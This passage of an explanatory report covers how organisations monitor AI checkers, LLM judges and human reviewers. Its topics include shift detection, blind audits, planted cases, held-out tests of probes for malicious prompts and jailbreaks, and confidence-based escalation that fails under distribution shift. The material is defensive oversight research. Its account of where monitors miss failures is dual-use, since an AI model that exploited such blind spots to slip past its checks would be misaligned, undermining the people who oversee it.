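Zhang and colleagues tested this on a language model that answered questions, with one human-labelled and 15 unlabelled questions at each step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. Their monitor, which used the AI's labels as well as the human ones, raised an alarm at about step 500. That was sooner than a monitor that used only the human labels, which raised one at step 530, but still about 3,500 questions after the error rate passed the limit. In a similar test on images, a monitor with no human labels never raised an alarm.

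### Monitoring in seven Toronto hospitals

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tried label-free monitoring on the past records of 143,049 patients. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The monitor compared batches of a classifier's outputs, much as Rabanser and colleagues had done, but with a different two-sample test.

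The monitor detected no overall shift when the researchers compared the COVID-19 period with earlier years. When they used a moving 14-day window, it detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave. The longer window had averaged out this brief change, but shorter windows contain fewer patients, which makes small changes harder to detect. The monitor also detected a change in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, but not a switch at two other hospitals to a more sensitive version of a third test. The changes in ordering were associated with a 0.12 drop in the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease.

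Retraining the model when the monitor detected a shift significantly improved its performance during the pandemic. That is encouraging, but the researchers chose several of the test periods because they already knew something had changed. A hospital would also want to know how many alarms its staff would have to investigate. If nothing changed, a daily test at the 5% level would still raise about 27 false alarms over the simulation's roughly 550 days, many of them in clusters because the windows overlap.

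### Signals from the review process itself

An organisation can also monitor its review process without access to the checker's scores. It can track how often reviewers override the AI, how often they disagree with each other, how many alerts they receive and how cases eventually turn out. These signals are easy to collect and can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but they become much less informative when reviewers follow the AI.

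The *override rate* should rise when an AI gets worse, but only if reviewers can tell bad advice from good. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, people overrode 39% of wrong advice and 28% of right advice. At those rates, a fall in the AI's accuracy from 75% to 40% would raise the override rate only from about 31% to 35%. If reviewers also became slightly more trusting, the rate might not rise at all. A falling override rate can mean that the AI has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking it.

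*Reviewer disagreement* has a similar problem. Suppose two reviewers working alone are each right on about 80% of yes-or-no cases, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 32% of cases. Now suppose both see the AI's verdict, and each independently adopts it 95% of the time without further thought. When the AI is wrong, they are both wrong in 92% of cases and disagree in only 8%. A manager who sees disagreement fall from 32% to 8% or less might conclude that the cases had become easier.

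*Alert volume* doesn't depend on the reviewers' judgment, but it is a poor measure of missed cases. If 1% of patients have a new disease that never triggers the sepsis alert, the number of alerts falls from 135 to about 134 per 1,000 patients. The number can also change for unrelated reasons, as when hospitals cancelled elective surgery in 2020. Managers could also track the share of alerts that reviewers confirm, but reviewers who follow the AI will confirm false alerts too.

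*Delayed outcomes*, such as a death or a cancer that surfaces later, are the best of these signals when they come from outside the review. They may take months or years to arrive, and treatment can change them. If a correct alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient recovers, the alert may look like a false alarm in the record.

The recorded outcome is often just the reviewer's decision. Suppose a stream contains 100 harmful posts and the AI flags 60 of them. Reviewers confirm all 60, but because they tend to follow the AI, they catch only 4 of the 40 it missed. The records then show 64 harmful posts, so the AI's recall appears to be 94% (60 of 64) when it is really 60%. A sequential monitor that treats these records as the right answers could run for years without raising an alarm.

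## How should a review process be designed and tested for cases nobody foresaw?

An organisation can't test a review process on a kind of case nobody has thought of, but it can keep every example of a known kind of failure out of the checker's training and see whether the process still catches it. Once the process is running, people can look for new failures among randomly chosen cases, including ones the AI passed with confidence. The organisation also has to decide which cases people judge, and what happens when there are more than they can review.

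### Holding out whole kinds of failure

Developers usually test a checker on a random share of their labelled cases, so the test cases come from the same sources as the training cases. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared this with a stricter test, using probes trained to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. Fomin collected 18 datasets, about 105,000 prompts in all, then trained a probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUROC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. Probes on three other language models lost between 8 and 16.5 points.

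Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could often classify a prompt correctly by recognising which dataset it came from. The datasets were easy to tell apart, since a classifier Fomin trained to do so was right 96.6% of the time. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap.

Holding out one dataset can leave a very similar one in the training data. Two of the datasets Fomin used consisted of openly harmful requests. The probes recognised 71% of these requests when Fomin held out one dataset at a time, but 45% when both were held out. For jailbreaks, and for instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs, holding out the whole category changed the result by only about one point. An organisation can't know in advance which of its categories will show a large drop, so it should hold out whole categories, as Feng and colleagues did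 with seven kinds of failure.

Results can vary widely between held-out kinds of case. A probe on one language model caught 99% of a set of attacks on AI agents, while a probe on another model caught none of them. The number of kinds in the test therefore matters more than the number of cases. If a checker handles all 20 held-out kinds well, and future kinds resemble a random draw from the same pool, it could still fail on up to 14% of those future kinds, at 95% confidence. Attackers also don't choose at random, and Fomin warns that the test doesn't measure robustness to people who adapt to the checker.

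The test requires a separate training run for each held-out group. That takes minutes with simple probes but could be very expensive with a large model. The test also evaluates the method of building a checker more than the finished checker, which the developer will normally train on all the groups. An organisation that buys its checker can't run the test unless the supplier cooperates.

### Stress-testing judges and reviewers

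An organisation can alter cases and check whether the verdicts change when they should, without retraining anything. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the research organisation RAND that does this for LLM judges. A language model rewrites answers whose correct grade is known. Some rewrites should change the verdict, such as turning an acceptable answer into one that breaks the rules, while others, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing the answer or making it longer, should not. People can accept, edit or reject each rewrite before it goes to the judge.

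Dev and colleagues tested four judges on four benchmarks and found none reliable on all four. They conclude that changes to formatting did more damage than changes to wording. The table gives the judges' average scores on three of the benchmarks, including a test that repeated the same text.

| Benchmark | Same text repeated | Formatting changed | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful content) | 68% | 50–62% | 72% |
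| FORTRESS (security risks) | 83% | 73–83% | 58% |
| PERSUADE (pupils' essays, graded 1 to 6) | 38% | 35–53% | 60% |

Only HarmBench shows a clear drop for all three formatting changes compared with repeated text. The judges did badly even on unchanged essays, so formatting may have contributed little to their low scores there.

The samples were also small, with about ten items per test on these benchmarks. A judge that gets six out of ten right could have a true accuracy anywhere from 26% to 88%. On the fourth benchmark, one judge caught 11 of 16 violations inserted into records of AI agents' work, and the other three caught 14 each, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tool therefore seems more useful for finding weaknesses than for ranking judges. It is cheap to run, but checking the rewrites takes work. People had to edit 14 of the 16 agent records in which a model was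 supposed to insert a violation.

A judge that passes has shown only that it can handle the changes it was tested on. Tests on human reviewers have the same limit. They should include both right and wrong AI advice, as in the joint activity testing of Morey and colleagues. For unfamiliar cases, an organisation would need to test reviewers on both familiar and unfamiliar cases, each with right and wrong advice, and compare them with reviewers who judge the same cases without AI. To detect a fall from 60% to 40% in the share of wrong advice that reviewers override, it would need roughly 95 independent judgments in each group.

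### Random audits without the AI's verdict

Suppose a checker handles 10,000 cases a week and passes 20 failures of a new kind. The organisation picks 500 of the 10,000 at random for people to judge. Each failure has a 5% chance of selection, so

chance of including at least one = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The audit would have to cover about 1,390 cases to raise the chance of including at least one failure to 95%. But if the failures continue at the same rate, four weekly audits of 500 cases each have a 98% chance of including at least one.

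The auditors also have to recognise the failure. Suppose they recognise 80% of the new failures when working alone but only 30% after seeing that the AI passed the case. The chance of finding at least one in a week is 56% without the AI's verdict and 26% with it. These rates are invented, but a difference that large is plausible, since the radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study missed far more cancers after the AI had called the X-rays normal. Auditors should therefore record their answer before they can see the AI's, and shouldn't know whether the AI flagged the case.

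Blind audits also produce better labels for monitoring than ordinary reviews do. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on thresholds for classifiers of text such as email, points out that cases confirmed as legitimate aren't a random sample, because they come from automatic clearance, analysts' reviews and customers' confirmations, each of which favours certain cases. A blind random audit avoids this selection and keeps the AI from influencing the reviewer's answer.

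An out-of-distribution detector can improve auditors' odds of finding unforeseen cases without giving them more cases to review. For example, it could rank all 10,000 cases by how unusual they are, and auditors could review 250 of the 1,000 most unusual and 250 of the rest.

| New failures among the strangest 1,000 | Chance that the audit includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 96% |
| 2 of 20 (the detector is no better than chance) | 66% |
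| None | 43% |

Using a detector here can help a lot, and does no harm even if the detector is useless. The last row is a real possibility, since the detectors in Feng and colleagues' benchmark missed nearly all of the insecure code. That is a good reason to keep devoting half the audit to cases that look ordinary. The organisation can still estimate its overall failure rate by counting each audited case from the strangest group as 4 cases and each of the others as 36.

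An audit of 500 cases is much better for discovering a problem than for measuring how often it occurs. If auditors find one failure in a simple random sample of that size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.005% to 1.1%. They may also lack the knowledge to recognise a new failure, in which case a larger sample won't help.

### Planted cases with known answers

In airport baggage screening, software can insert an image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and then tell the screener it was a test. Other review teams could plant old scans with a confirmed cancer, or posts known to break the rules. Because the answers are known, a manager can measure how much reviewers miss without waiting for real failures. Planted cases also make bad cases less rare, which may counteract the low-prevalence effect.

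Where the organisation plants the cases affects what the test measures. Suppose it feeds 100 harmful posts into the start of a moderation system, the AI refers 60 of them to moderators, and the moderators catch 54. The system's recall is 54%. If the organisation had planted the posts directly in the moderators' queue, it would have measured 90% and learned nothing about the 40 that the AI passed.

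Planted cases take up reviewers' time, and someone has to withdraw them before anyone acts on them. They must also look real, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes.

The main weakness of planted cases is that somebody had to think of each one. A screener who has seen 200 planted guns has had good practice at finding guns but none at finding a weapon that nobody has imagined. She may even look less carefully for anything that isn't on the list of planted items.

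To reduce this problem, a separate team could keep inventing new kinds of planted cases and record how many reviewers catch each kind the first time, before getting any feedback on it. This first-time catch rate is a better guide to how reviewers will handle an unforeseen case than their score on familiar kinds. It is probably still too optimistic, because the team can only plant cases that people can imagine.

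### Escalation with a guarantee

When people can't read everything, an organisation can let an AI judge decide only when it is confident and escalate the remaining cases. The difficulty is choosing how confident is confident enough. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a method for judges that pick the better of two answers. It chooses a confidence threshold, λ, for which

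P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here α is the disagreement the organisation will tolerate, and δ is the risk that an unlucky set of calibration cases leads to a bad threshold.

People first label a few hundred calibration cases. The method starts with a very high threshold and counts how often the judge disagrees with the human labels on cases above it. From that count it calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the limit exceeds α. If α and δ are both 10%, a threshold qualifies if the judge disagrees with people on none of 22 cases above it, or on at most five of 100.

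Jung and colleagues measure the judge's confidence by prompting it several times, each time with different examples of people's choices, and averaging the results. A cheap model judges first, and a stronger one takes over if the first isn't confident enough. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and the organisation can send the case to a person.

On real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the full system decided 63% of the cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The models are old now, but the guarantee doesn't depend on their quality, because the system decides fewer cases when the judge is weaker.

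The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The system still met its target more than 90% of the time, though at the 85% target it gave verdicts on only 55% of the cases. But all the conversations came from the same collection, so the users' questions were probably similar.

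A related guarantee failed under a larger shift. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) set thresholds on one benchmark and applied them to another, with a target of at most 10% errors. The table shows the results for a 32-billion-parameter judge. RewardBench is the easier benchmark.

| Threshold set on | Tested on | Share of cases judged | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | RewardBench | 98% | 9.8% |
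| RewardBench | Chatbot Arena | 98% | 20.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | Chatbot Arena | 55% | 9.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | RewardBench | 71% | 3.8% |

To keep its error rate within the limit on Chatbot Arena, the judge had to escalate 45% of cases. With the confidence threshold from the easier benchmark, it escalated only 2%, and its error rate was twice the limit. Escalation by confidence therefore missed many of the cases that needed human review.

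Even a valid guarantee covers only average performance, so a judge can meet its target while getting every case of a rare new kind wrong.

Meeting the guarantee on difficult material can also leave people to review nearly all the cases. When Badshah and colleagues calibrated a smaller judge on hard reasoning questions, it gave a verdict on only 2.3% of them.

#### When calibration cases no longer match

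Researchers have found ways to relax the requirement that new cases resemble the calibration cases, but each depends on its own assumption. For example, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that, for LLM judges, reweighting the calibration cases to match the new mix works only if they include every kind of case that now occurs. *CS-WCP* (2026) handles uncertainty about how common each group of cases has become. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes fully relaxing the requirement as an open problem.

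*ConformalGuard* gives a limit on how far the false positive rate can rise when the good cases change. If their distribution shifts by ε, a threshold set for a false positive rate of α can produce a rate of up to α + ε. Suppose the target is 1%, and a new kind of harmless email makes up 2% of the good ones. The false positive rate could then rise to 3%. To use this limit, the organisation would need to know ε, which it doesn't know for an unforeseen kind of email.

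The mismatch may also be hard to see from the inputs. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that users' prompts can stay the same while a new chatbot answers them in a style that the judge overrates. It recommends checking, for each new chatbot, whether the calibrated scores match human labels on average. Suppose the scores imply that 80% of the answers are good, but people approve only 70% of a random sample of 200. That gap is too large to be chance, so the organisation should recalibrate the scores or stop reporting them. An average gap of zero is weaker evidence that the scores are sound, because a rare failure would hardly change the average.

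### Correcting a judge's totals

Sometimes an organisation doesn't need the right verdict on each case, only the share of answers that are good. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, compare ways to correct an imperfect judge's total. They recommend a formula from medical screening:

true share = (share accepted + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of good answers the judge accepts, and q₀ is the share of bad answers it rejects. Both come from a human-labelled calibration set.

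Suppose half the calibration answers are good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. It accepts 60% overall, 10 points too many. Now suppose 80% of a better chatbot's answers are good. If the judge's two error rates stay the same, it accepts 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%.

| Method | What must stay the same | Estimate (truth: 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Report the judge's share | Nothing, but the judge's errors must cancel out | 78% |
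| Subtract the old 10-point gap | The gap between the judge's share and the truth | 68% |
| Use the old precision for accepted and rejected answers | The chance that an answer is good, given the verdict | 61% |
| Use the formula above | The judge's error rates on good and bad answers | 80% |

The formula still works when the share of good answers changes because it doesn't use the old share. Subtracting the gap works well when the human labels come from the current stream, as in Zhang and colleagues' monitoring method in the previous section, but it fails here because the gap comes from old data. The judge's uncorrected figure happens to be close to the truth because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancel out at this share.

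But the formula can make the estimate worse if the bad answers are of a new kind. Suppose half the chatbot's bad answers contain a new fault, and the judge accepts 90% of those. The judge now accepts 84% of all answers, which the formula adjusts to 90%. The true share of good answers is still 80%, so the correction has increased the error from 4 points to 10. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on constant error rates, which differences in length, style or type of prompt could change.

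The correction also needs many labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena and found that none was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one from human labels alone. An organisation that can collect 200 human labels for such a task would do better to use them all on a random sample of current answers, which would also work for new kinds of fault that people can recognise.

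### Having the person judge first

If reviewers record their judgment before seeing the AI's, the AI can't influence that initial judgment. The organisation also gets a record of how well its reviewers do unaided, and the reviewers keep practising. The process still needs a rule for what happens after the AI's answer appears, because reviewers may drop a correct judgment.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' mammography study gives an idea of the size of this problem, although the readings with and without AI took place in separate sessions. If every suspicion from either reading had counted, the radiologists would have caught about 85% of the cancers, compared with 81% without AI and 75% with it. An organisation could get much of this benefit by letting the AI add suspicions freely but asking a second person to approve any withdrawal. This would also produce more false alarms, and the radiologists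 in the study already raised many.

Having the person judge first also removes most of the time savings, because they have to examine every case in full. It makes most sense where errors would be very serious. Elsewhere, an organisation could require it for a random 5% of cases, which would also serve as a blind audit. Reviewers shouldn't know in advance which cases those are, so the organisation would have to hide the AI's answer briefly on the other cases too.

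### Spare capacity for strange days

All these arrangements depend on reviewers having time for the cases they receive. Suppose an AI refers 400 of its 10,000 daily cases to reviewers who can handle 500. If cases arrive independently, referrals will rarely exceed 460 a day, and the reviewers can keep up. Then a popular app changes its file format, and the AI starts referring another 1,000 harmless cases a day because they look unfamiliar. The reviewers now receive 1,400 cases a day, and after five days 4,500 are waiting. Waymo's remote staff faced the same kind of surge during the San Francisco power cut.

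Raising the threshold for referral would clear the queue, but the AI would then decide the cases it is least prepared for. Holding every case is safer if delay does little harm, as with a post awaiting publication, but a patient who may have sepsis can't wait five days.

Reviewers could also group similar cases and check a random sample from each group. If they find nothing wrong in a sample of 60, up to 5% of that group could still be bad, by the rule of three. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one bad case can do.

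An organisation can prepare for a surge in referrals by training staff who normally do less urgent work to help with reviews, and by deciding in advance what happens to cases that nobody has reviewed. It can rehearse by replaying an ordinary day with three times the referrals. Random audits should continue during a surge, even though they are the easiest work to postpone, because new failures are most likely then.

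In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, written on behalf of five radiology societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) recommend that hospitals define in advance whom to notify when an AI tool's performance drops and how the department will work while staff investigate. A department can fall back on human reading only if enough people are available to do it.

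### What regulators ask for

Brady and colleagues also recommend testing a tool on local data before use, at least once a year for many tools, and again when a new version arrives. In January 2024 they knew of no specific regulatory requirement for manufacturers to monitor AI performance over time.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance encouraging makers of AI-enabled medical devices to plan how they will monitor performance after release. The guidance isn't legally binding.

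The European Union's 2024 AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. Makers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. They must also design the system so that people can notice anomalies, override its output and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to trained people with the authority to act. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

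Neither the US draft nor the AI Act prescribes blind audits or tests on held-out kinds of failure. For continuous monitoring, Brady and colleagues suggest comparing the AI's output with the radiologist's final report. If the radiologist saw the output before writing the report, that comparison will miss any AI errors the radiologist accepted.
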